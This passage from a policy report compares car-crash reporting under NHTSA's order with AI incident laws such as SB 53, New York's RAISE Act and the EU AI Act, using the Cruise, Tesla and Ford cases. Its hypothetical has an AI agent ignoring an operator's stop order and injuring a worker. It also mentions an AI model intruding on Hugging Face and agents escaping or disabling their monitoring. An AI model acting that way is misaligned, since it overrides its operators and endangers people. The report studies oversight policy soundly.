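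| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery that the incident poses that risk | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reasonable belief, as in New York | Apparently 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link to the AI system, established or reasonably likely; the outer limit runs from awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 15 days at most (10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure) |
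| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the developer's model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53 doesn't define "discovery". A developer could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it has established every element of the law's definition of such an incident, including that the model caused the injury. On that reading, a slow investigation postpones the deadline, and a company that would rather not report has a reason not to finish investigating.

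New York's reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a developer to delay the start of the 72-hour reporting period, because the period can begin before the developer formally concludes that an incident occurred. A developer could still delay forming a reasonable belief by not reading its logs.

Article 73 instead requires the provider to report as soon as it finds that a causal link is reasonably likely. It also sets an outer limit that runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so an unfinished investigation can't delay the report indefinitely. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule is meant to prevent the loss of evidence, the same concern that led NHTSA to accept unverified allegations.

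Under the EU Code, a developer follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its report if it learns more.

### One incident under every rule

Suppose a frontier developer sells an AI agent that controls pumps for a Dutch water utility, a use that the AI Act would probably class as high-risk. On Monday, March 1, an operator orders the agent to stop. The agent keeps the pumps running, and a pipe bursts and seriously injures a worker. The water supply continues. The utility emails the developer that evening, blaming the agent. On Thursday, March 4, an engineer reads the logs and concludes that the agent probably ignored the order. On Friday, March 12, the developer finishes its investigation and rules out a faulty pump. Assume all the AI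 laws are in force and apply to this incident.

| Rule | Clock starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| The Order's present rule, if it covered AI | March 1 | March 6 |
| The Order's 2021 rule, if it covered AI | March 1 | March 2, with an update on March 11 |
| New York, and Illinois if its period is the same | March 4 | March 7 |
| EU Article 73 | March 4, with the outer limit running from March 1 | At once, and by March 16 at the latest |
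| EU Code of Practice | March 1 | March 16 |
| SB 53, if the engineer's conclusion is discovery | March 4 | March 19 |
| SB 53, if discovery needs a finished investigation | March 12 | March 27 |

If the investigation lasted until April 30, the last date in the table would move to May 15 and the others would stay the same. If California then cut its deadline from 15 days to five but still counted from the end of the investigation, it would hear about the injury on May 5, two months after New York.

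The agent might also be running at other utilities, where it could kill someone at any time. If the engineer realized this on March 4, SB 53 would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, by March 5. This is the only California deadline shorter than the Order's, and it too depends on what the developer has discovered.

If an AI law copied NHTSA's definition of notice word for word, each message claiming that a chatbot is lying or out of control could count as notice of an alleged incident, and the maker of a popular chatbot receives a steady stream of them. Car makers get odd complaints too, but an allegation of a crash has to include a physical impact. An AI law could count notice only from certain sources, such as an organization that the model has harmed, a public authority or the developer's own staff. It could also define notice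 by an observable event, such as unauthorized access to an outside computer. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own test, so a message from the victim could have started the reporting period.

### What Cruise left out

The clearest enforcement case under the Order concerns an incomplete report. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

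According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise employees summarized the crash for NHTSA on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a technical problem cut off that part. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day. That afternoon it also filed its one-day report, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash but left out the dragging.

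According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise again omitted the dragging from the report due on the tenth day, which it filed on October 11, and first described the dragging in an update on November 3. The agency asserted that Cruise had known about it when filing both earlier reports.

Cruise settled with NHTSA in September 2024 and paid $1.5 million. At today's maximum penalty of $27,874 a day, two incomplete reports left uncorrected for 31 and 23 days would also come to about $1.5 million, though the consent order does not show how the parties set the settlement amount. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

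The settlement also gave NHTSA much more information than the Order requires. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its vehicles and miles by zip code, its important software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Its managers had to meet with the agency each quarter. These duties were to last two years, and NHTSA could extend them for a third year.

In November 2024 Cruise also resolved a federal criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It admitted the offense and paid a $500,000 fine. A three-year deferred prosecution agreement allows the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California to prosecute if Cruise breaks the terms, which include a safety compliance program and annual reports. Prosecutors credited Cruise for cooperating and for no longer employing the people it held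 responsible.

NHTSA had the video by the day after the crash, so the false report did not hide the dragging for long. But an agency that screens thousands of written reports must be able to trust them. A similar omission by an AI developer would be harder to punish in California, where the form requires only "a short and plain statement" of the incident. A developer could describe a model's escape and leave out what the model did afterward without clearly breaking that requirement, although SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The criminal charge against Cruise rested on a federal investigation, so a charge over a false report to a state office would probably have to rest on some other law.

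### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla concerns the timing of its crash reports. In August 2025 the agency said it had found numerous Tesla reports on crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them, according to NHTSA (2025). It filed many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

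In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on September 25, NHTSA listed 123 reports that might be late and asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash. The date matters because the Order's deadline runs from notice, not from the crash. A report filed six months after a crash is on time if the company first heard about the crash in the week it filed.

In Tesla's case, the data may have reached the company's computers long before any employee looked at it. Tesla had given the source of some reports as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what that meant and when the first employee had learned of each crash. If a message from the car counts as notice when it arrives, those reports could be months late. The Order's wording supports this stricter reading because it lists vehicle reports among the information that counts as notice and doesn't require anyone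 to have read them. But NHTSA also asked about faulty communication modules in the cars. If a module never sent the data, Tesla may have had no notice until it learned of the crash some other way.

In the September letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that the company had learned of from customers' claims and hadn't reported. On October 10 NHTSA replaced the letter with a revised version that dropped this request. The agency now asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not support, and why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people and that Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver. Tesla's reply was due on November 21, 2025. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed the inquiry or sought a penalty.

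The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is $139,356,994. At the daily rate, penalties reach that maximum after a total of about 5,000 days of violation. If all 123 reports were late and NHTSA treated them as one series, an average delay of 41 days would reach it. The Cruise settlement suggests that NHTSA would accept much less.

AI developers also store far more data than their employees read, and an automated monitor may flag an event days before anyone opens the alert. A law that counts its reporting deadline from discovery or belief should make clear whether the count starts when the alert is issued. Otherwise a developer could get more time to report by leaving alerts unread.

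### Penalties in the AI laws

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on its severity. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Both states limit these penalties to large developers. The Order's penalties apply to every company NHTSA has served with it, including start-ups.

For a company above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that maximum would be $300 million.

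The Order's daily rate also gives a late company a reason to hurry. The maximum penalty for a single missing report passes $1 million on the 36th day and keeps rising. A developer that misses California's deadline may face the same $1 million limit after a week as after a year, unless a court counts each day as a separate violation. The court might still impose more of that $1 million for a long delay. A daily penalty would suit a reporting deadline better, because filing sooner would always save the developer money.

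### Whether faster reports improve safety

NHTSA changed its deadlines in 2023 and 2025, but comparing the number of reported crashes before and after would reveal little about the deadlines' effect, because the 2025 amendment also changed which crashes count and the number of cars with automated features kept growing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody has tried to assess whether the Order's safety benefit justifies its burden. Level 2 reports have informed investigations, which is a good reason to collect them but does not show that a one-day deadline is better than five days, or five better than 15. The study of data breach laws that Wei and Heim cite does not show which deadline works best either, because it measured the effect of having to report at all.

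The Cruise crash is a good argument for getting facts to regulators quickly, though not for the one-day report itself. Other cars with the same software could have failed to detect a person underneath them, so NHTSA had an obvious reason to want the facts at once. It learned the most important fact, that the car had dragged a person, from the video, while the report due that day left it out. A five-day deadline would have given Cruise more time to write a complete account, but Cruise omitted the dragging again on October 11, more than a week after the crash.

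The same case for speed applies when many customers are using a model while its developer investigates a dangerous fault in it. But California's 15-day deadline has applied for less than a year and New York's 72-hour deadline has not taken effect, so there is no record yet to compare them. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require the summary to include how long developers took to report them.

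## Who finds out: dependence on the company's own data

The Order's deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash, so a company never has to report a crash it never hears about. NHTSA warns in its guide to the data that Level 2 cars vary widely in how much they send their makers. Some send detailed crash data almost immediately, and others send almost nothing. How much AI developers learn about incidents similarly depends on where their models run and who keeps the logs.

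### Why it can pay not to look

Suppose two car makers have equally safe fleets, and 100 crashes in each fleet meet the Order's tests in a year. The first maker's cars alert it whenever an air bag deploys, and it learns of 90 of its crashes, a detection share of 90%. The second relies on owners and their lawyers and learns of 20, a detection share of 20%. Both comply, because both report every crash they know about. But in NHTSA's public data, the first appears to have four and a half times as many crashes as the second. It also has more deadlines to meet and more reports for investigators to question.

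The Order doesn't require a company to look for crashes. According to NHTSA, a company also doesn't have to take steps to gather further details after its first report.

In its comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), the nonprofit product-testing organization, called the reliance on notice a significant weakness. It argued that manufacturers can claim they have nothing to report because they don't collect telemetry on crashes, even though many use data from the same cars to develop their products. It had already complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that many companies "drastically underreported crashes" and that the 2025 amendment did nothing about it.

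Car makers do have other reasons to collect crash data. It helps them find faults and defend themselves when a driver wrongly blames the software. For some companies, those benefits will outweigh the trouble of filing more reports. But the Order still adds a little work for companies that collect the data, and it doesn't penalize companies for not collecting it.

### Two fatal crashes in Ford cars

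The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. In March 2026 it published its findings on two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es driving in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 mode. On February 24, 2024, one hit a stationary Honda on a San Antonio highway at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, killing two people. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

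Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on March 8, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The driver had posted about it on an internet forum for Mach-E owners that Ford employees monitor. The company obtained the police report and notified NHTSA the next day. That met the one-day deadline then in force for fatal crashes, although two weeks had passed since the crash.

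Ford took longer to learn of the Philadelphia crash. On April 2 a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. NTSB then contacted Ford for details, and Ford first heard about the crash on April 4, 32 days after it happened.

Both cars had been sending Ford data through two telemetry programs that collected information on how BlueCruise performed. Each car also had onboard recorders and an optional system, 911 Assist, that could call for help after a crash.

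| Source | What it records | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telemetry program | Speed, location and BlueCruise status, once a second on approved highways | Ten minutes of the trip, ending 5.5 minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Second telemetry program | Alerts to inattentive drivers, in a random selection of cars | Data until 6 seconds before impact | Data until 23 seconds before impact |
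| 911 Assist | Crash location, restraint deployment, basic vehicle movement | No call | Call started about 2 seconds after impact |
| BlueCruise module in the car | System status, detected objects, camera images | Nothing from the crash | Data from 2 seconds before impact |

Ford had designed both telemetry programs to evaluate BlueCruise, not to find crashes that it had to report, and neither transmitted whether an air bag had deployed. Ford could therefore learn from a car's data that the driver had looked away from the road for too long, but not that the car had crashed a few seconds later.

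In Philadelphia, though, 911 Assist did send information about the crash. The emergency call, which included the status of the car's restraints, took about seven minutes to complete, and crash data also went to Ford. Those data didn't show whether BlueCruise was on. The second telemetry program's last record showed the car in hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact, which was within the Order's 30-second window. Someone who compared the two records would have had good reason to suspect a reportable crash.

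It is unclear when each record reached Ford. If both arrived before April 4, the question is whether unread data counts as notice, as it is with Tesla's late reports. There was no such clue in San Antonio. Ford ships its cars with 911 Assist switched off, and the driver there had probably never turned it on.

The on-board recorders were useful only after investigators knew about the crashes. Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring data. NTSB found that without Ford's cooperation, neither it nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was running. The San Antonio module had recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power as the explanation, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived.

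Such cases were common for Ford. It filed 35 Level 2 reports for July 2021 through December 2025, and NHTSA's database gives a source for 24 of them. Sixteen came from drivers or their representatives, and two from owners' complaints to NHTSA. The database lists telemetry as the source for two more, but one of those involved a test of an experimental system, and in the other the driver had reported the crash to Ford. There is no clear example of telemetry alerting Ford to a customer's crash.

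### How much of Tesla's total comes from telemetry

Over the same four and a half years, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85% of the total. One other maker filed 99 and another 60. Eight filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine filed fewer than ten. NTSB found that about 74% of all reports came from telemetry, and that Tesla filed 95% of those.

Tesla's 2,439 reports were 85% of the total, so there were about 2,870 altogether, of which other makers filed about 430. About 2,120 of the reports came from telemetry, including about 2,020 of Tesla's. Without the telemetry reports, Tesla would have about 420 and the other makers about 330, and Tesla's share would fall from 85% to about 56%.

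That calculation assumes that without telemetry, the companies wouldn't have learned about any of these crashes. But some owners would have complained or sued, and some crashes would have made the news. The table shows the results if a quarter or half of the telemetry reports would have come in another way.

| Assumption | Tesla | All other makers | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports as filed | 2,439 | About 430 | 85% |
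| No telemetry reports | About 420 | About 330 | 56% |
| A quarter would have surfaced anyway | About 925 | About 355 | 72% |
| Half would have surfaced anyway | About 1,430 | About 380 | 79% |

Even under the last assumption, the difference between Tesla and everyone else shrinks from about 2,010 reports to about 1,050, so telemetry explains much of the gap but not all of it. Without its telemetry reports, Tesla would still have more than four times as many reports as the next maker filed by all routes.

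Tesla's customers may use its system more, or the system may perform worse in some conditions. NTSB accepted that differences in sensors and performance might contribute, but thought the disparity was too large for them to explain fully. Level 2 features are also common in other companies' cars. In a study of nine other large car makers, 54% of model year 2023 vehicles could keep themselves centered in a lane and 68% had adaptive cruise control, which together make a Level 2 system. It is hard to believe that several of these companies had fewer than ten serious Level 2 crashes in over four years.

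The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes, but none of its figures measures any company's detection share. Measuring that would require comparing the company's reports with an independent list. If investigators found 50 reportable crashes in police files and the company had reported 20 of them, its estimated detection share would be 40%. That estimate would be too high if the company was more likely to hear about crashes in police files than about other crashes.

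Aviation has managed something similar. Wei and Heim cite a study's estimate that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Airports and airlines have plenty of witnesses and a damaged aircraft to inspect, so 91% is probably an optimistic target for privately owned cars, and even more so for chatbots.

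### Proposals for finding more crashes

NTSB recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to send their manufacturers a notice of any crash that meets the Order's reporting criteria. It also recommends requiring the cars to record whether the driver-assistance system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and which safety systems had faults. NTSB (2026) sent both recommendations to NHTSA on April 14 and asked for a reply within 90 days.

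Sixteen car makers already offer free automatic crash notification on at least some models sold in the United States, and the European Union has required it in new types of car since 2018. All new passenger cars in the EU must also record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. This requirement covers the steering and speed functions that make up a Level 2 system, though it doesn't mention Level 2 by name.

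American regulators have been slower. NTSB first recommended recording and reporting requirements for automated driving in 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida. In 2024 NHTSA required ordinary crash recorders to capture 20 seconds instead of 5, but it didn't add any data on automation. It planned to consider adding such data, but dropped the plan in 2025. In its March report, NTSB judged that its 2017 recommendations had been handled unacceptably, closed them, and replaced them with the new ones.

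Telemetry that reports crashes would still miss some reportable ones. A car can detect when its air bags deploy but not whether a passenger later went to the hospital, and a slow collision with a cyclist may not set them off. Owners can also opt out of Ford's data sharing and still use BlueCruise, so NHTSA would have to decide whether they could opt out of crash notification too.

Consumer Reports proposed changing the Order so that a manufacturer with the technical capability to receive data or monitor how its cars perform would have a duty to identify and report incidents. This could apply to cars already on the road, whereas NTSB's recommendation covers only new ones. Ford, for example, might have had to program its existing systems to look for crashes. But a company could escape the duty by building cars with less monitoring capability, so the proposal would work better alongside a minimum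 requirement for telemetry.

NHTSA kept the Order as it was. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it said that notice can come from any source, not only telemetry, and that it reviews police reports, media reports and consumer complaints to make sure companies are reporting the crashes they should. In response to a different proposal, for hardware to verify reports, it said that vehicle design standards fall outside an incident reporting program. By the same reasoning, NTSB's telemetry requirement would belong in a separate rule.

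The first part of that answer does not address the objection. A broad definition of notice prevents a company from ignoring a complaint it has received, but it does not help the company learn of crashes that nobody mentions to it.

NHTSA's own checks are a better answer, at least for the worst crashes. Police investigate fatal crashes closely, and both Ford drivers told officers at the scene that the car had been driving itself. An analyst who read those police reports could have found both cases without Ford's help. But far more crashes end with a deployed air bag and a minor injury, and in those the police may never ask about driver assistance. If they don't ask and the driver doesn't mention it, the police report won't show that a Level 2 system was in use.

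### What an AI developer can see

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can store every prompt and answer and have automated monitors search them for signs of trouble. This record is more complete than any car's telemetry because it captures the whole interaction, not just the last few seconds. But it doesn't include what happens outside the conversation. If someone follows a chatbot's dangerous advice and ends up in the hospital, the developer's logs won't show it, just as a car maker can't tell from an air bag signal whether anyone was hurt.

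| Where the model runs | What the developer can usually see | What it is likely to miss | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer's own company | Prompts, actions and network traffic | Activity that nobody reviews | Staff, outside victims |
| The developer's own app | Conversations and account details | Harm that happens afterward | Users, families, police |
| A business customer whose data the developer has agreed not to store | Volume of use, and alerts raised at the time | The content, once the request is finished | The customer |
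| Another company's product | Requests from that company | Who the user was and what the product did with the answer | The product's maker and its users |
| Downloaded open weights | Perhaps the number of downloads | Almost everything else | Hosting companies, victims, researchers |

Many business customers insist that the developer keep no record of their prompts, often for good reasons such as protecting patients or trade secrets. A monitor may still check each request as it arrives, but if it misses something, the developer can't review the prompts later. After a complaint, the developer may be unable to tell whether its model was involved.

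A developer may not learn about incidents in products that other companies build on its model. For example, a travel company might build a booking agent on the model and sell it under its own name. When the agent does something harmful, the user complains to the travel company, which may treat the problem as a bug in its own software and fix it without telling the developer. The same fault could affect hundreds of other products built on the model.

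A developer can have access to all the relevant records and still learn of an incident later than the people it affects. This happened in July 2026 with internal use, which ought to be the easiest case because the developer controls both the model and the network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring flagged the intrusion, and it published an account on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams got in touch.

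Open-weight models are the opposite extreme, because no data goes back to the developer once someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers. A law could require developers to build in a reporting function, but anyone who controls the software can remove it, so NTSB's remedy for cars has no good equivalent here. Companies that host open models for others see how the models behave and could have duties of their own, but those duties wouldn't cover someone running a model on a private machine.

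This could distort AI incident data as it does car data. A developer that carefully monitors models on its own servers might file a dozen reports in a year, while one that releases weights might file none, even if its models do more harm. NTSB could calculate telemetry's share only because the Order's form includes a question about how the company learned of each crash. California's form for AI developers has no such question. Adding one, along with a question about where the model was running, would take very little effort and would at least make the problem visible.

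### Reports from victims, the public and staff

A state that receives reports only from developers will miss the incidents that developers miss. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people when knowledge of incidents is spread among them. Their main example is pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and hospitals all contribute to the reporting network because a manufacturer can't see who falls ill after using its product. They also describe an emergency room study in which medical staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others.

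Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, so a company in Hugging Face's position could tell the state that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. The state could send the technical details to the large developers and ask them to search their logs. That would be much quicker than waiting for each developer to work out on its own whether its model was involved.

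Forwarding reports would also make it harder for a developer to say it didn't know. Car makers read the complaints that owners file with NHTSA, and two of Ford's 35 reports began this way. Even under SB 53's discovery test, a developer would find it awkward not to investigate a detailed complaint it had received from the state.

The state would need staff to filter out the many mistaken complaints about popular chatbots. It would probably also need separate forms for ordinary users and for organizations whose systems a model has damaged.

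Employees are the best source for incidents that never leave the company. Aviation again offers a model. According to Wei and Heim, its regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer on another team who came across an incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It would be simpler to protect anyone at the company who reports an incident.

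### Duties to log and monitor

SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep logs, but large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its framework to review automated alerts every day and then ignored them could therefore be in breach, even if it never discovered an incident. But developers write their own frameworks, and vague promises are easier to keep than specific ones.

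The EU's rules come closer to requiring companies to look for incidents. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents as well as report them. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to check sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report problems to them. Ford's voluntary practice of reading an owners' forum would be close to a requirement under the Code.

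The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations using the systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and a user organization that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. This resembles NTSB's two recommendations, in that the detailed record stays with the customer, like the recorder in a car, and the provider receives a message when something goes wrong. These rules would help with the travel company's booking agent only if the law classed the agent as high-risk, which it probably wouldn't.

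Keeping the record with the customer also reduces the privacy risk, which is considerable if developers store everything. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in unreleased products and source code. A thief could steal those logs, a court could order the developer to hand them over, and employees could read them. Some customers would switch to open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer would see nothing.

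A useful crash notification can be small. Ford's programs collected location data and tracked where drivers were looking, but neither was needed to find a reportable crash. A message with the time, the vehicle's identity, the air bag status and whether BlueCruise had been on in the last 30 seconds would have been enough to start an inquiry. An AI developer could similarly hold an agent's recent activity for a short time, then delete it unless the agent had made a forbidden connection or disabled its monitoring.

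That approach suits events a computer can recognize as they happen. It works badly for misuse discovered only after even a six-month log has been deleted. Keeping every conversation for years would help investigators in those few cases, but it would reduce everyone else's privacy. A better compromise would be to keep only the small number of conversations a monitor flags as touching on weapons or cyberattacks for longer, with strict limits on who may read them. Investigators would still lose the conversations the monitor failed to flag.

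## Counting incidents without knowing how much a system was used

Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes in 2023 that a person might have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of crash reports filed under the Order. The count nearly tripled, but Waymo's driverless mileage grew from 9 million to 40 million, so the cars had about a third fewer such crashes per mile. With counts this small the improvement might be chance, but there is no reason in these figures to think the cars got worse. The comparison was possible only because Waymo publishes its mileage, which the Order doesn't require.

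### Three numbers behind every count

The number of reports a regulator should expect depends on three things:

expected reports = true rate × exposure × detection share

The true rate is the number of reportable events per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles. Exposure is the amount of use, and the detection share is the fraction of reportable events that the company reports. The table applies the formula to two imaginary driving systems.

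| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Miles driven | 100 million | 40 million |
| Reportable crashes | 200 | 200 |
| Detection share | 90% | 25% |
| Reports filed | 180 | 50 |
| Reports per million miles | 1.8 | 1.25 |

System B crashes two and a half times as often per mile as System A, but System A has more than three times as many reports. Dividing reports by mileage narrows the gap but still makes System A look worse, with 1.8 reports per million miles to System B's 1.25. To recover the true crash rates, a regulator would also have to divide by the share of each system's crashes that are detected, which it usually doesn't know. Mileage is therefore most useful for robotaxis, whose operators find out about nearly all their crashes.

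### Why NHTSA does not collect mileage

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have built or are operating, or how far those vehicles have driven. NHTSA warns users of its public data that it hasn't adjusted any company's incident count for differences in the number of vehicles or the distance driven.

In 2017, four years before the Order, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with automated controls switched on. The Order required the crash reports but not the mileage. In 2026, NTSB replaced its recommendation with proposals for crash notification and onboard recording that don't mention mileage.

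In the 2026 consultation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, took up the request and asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location for each company's whole fleet, in a standard format (IIHS, 2026). It also proposed moving the reporting thresholds closer to those for police reports, which would offset some of the extra work by reducing the number of crashes companies have to report.

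NHTSA declined to require mileage reporting. It said that this would add to the reporting burden and change the focus of a program not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also said that it can already ask for mileage during an investigation.

That is mostly a reasonable answer for finding defects. If three cars with the same software drive into parked fire engines, investigators should look at the software whatever the fleet's mileage. But NHTSA also has to choose which patterns to investigate. Suppose one company reports 4 collisions with cyclists in one year and 12 in the next. If its mileage tripled, its cars may be driving as they did before, but if its mileage stayed the same, a software update may have made them worse. The agency would have to ask the company for its mileage, and it might not do so if it assumed the fleet had grown.

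The argument that reporting mileage would be a burden is weak for robotaxi operators, who know how far their cars drive. Reporting a monthly total for each city would probably take them less time than the two hours NHTSA allows for a single crash report. The agency's settlement with Cruise had already required regular mileage reports.

Use is harder to measure for Level 2 cars. A manufacturer whose cars send no data back doesn't know how far their owners drove with the system on. It could report how many cars it had sold with the feature, but some owners use it every day and others never do. A telemetry requirement would supply the missing mileage as well as data on the missing crashes.

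During the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, 2021 to 2024, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to file annual mileage totals, and its Public Utilities Commission collected mileage from the robotaxi services it licensed. Test mileage is a poor denominator for crashes in driverless service because many test cars have a safety driver. The state's data also covers only California, and Waymo drove more than half of its driverless miles in that period in Phoenix. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that neither California's crash database nor the federal one makes it easy to compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

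### How researchers compare Waymo with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues, who work with IIHS, began with 1,692 records filed under the Order for fully self-driving vehicles. Many described the same crash, because a company had updated its report or two companies had each filed one. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or it wasn't really a crash, such as when a parking gate arm came down on a car.

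The remaining 736 crashes still couldn't be compared with police records, because companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded the cost of the car's sensors, since even a light tap can ruin an expensive sensor. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%).

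That test is subjective, and the descriptions are often vague. The researchers checked their ratings by searching the records for signs of police involvement. They found such signs for 68% of the crashes they had rated as reportable and 16% of those they had rated as too minor, so their ratings were at least related to whether the police were involved.

Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo had driven 50 million miles this way, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

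Another 41 of the crashes involved driverless Cruise cars. In 2023, Cruise had 38 crashes and Waymo had 16. Waymo was the only company that published enough mileage data for the study to calculate a crash rate, so the researchers could not tell whether Cruise's cars drove worse or just drove more.

The comparison also has to cover the same kinds of roads. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. The match is still approximate. For example, the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places Waymo did not serve.

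*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, matches the driving more closely by comparing the company's cars with human drivers of the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places. It also gives more weight to the human crash rate in neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, which matters because busy city centers tend to have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

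Waymo now applies this method to 271.3 million driverless miles, its total through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% below the human rate.

The human benchmark includes a correction for crashes that people don't report. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, so this uncertain national estimate affects the size of Waymo's advantage but not whether it has one.

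Robotaxis often travel empty, which may also bias the comparison. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, so those crashes had fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its car or not, and that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an air bag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than the human benchmark, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

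These results apply only to the driving they cover. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November that California had called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. This is consistent with the 82% figure because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles to judge. Cars with a low average crash rate on city streets can still have a dangerous fault elsewhere, so regulators were right not to dismiss the freeway incidents because of the low rate.

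All of these studies depend on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Outsiders can check the crashes, because Waymo lists the NHTSA report number of each one, but they can't check the mileage. Still, if Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, the company would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to get these results, which is hard to believe.

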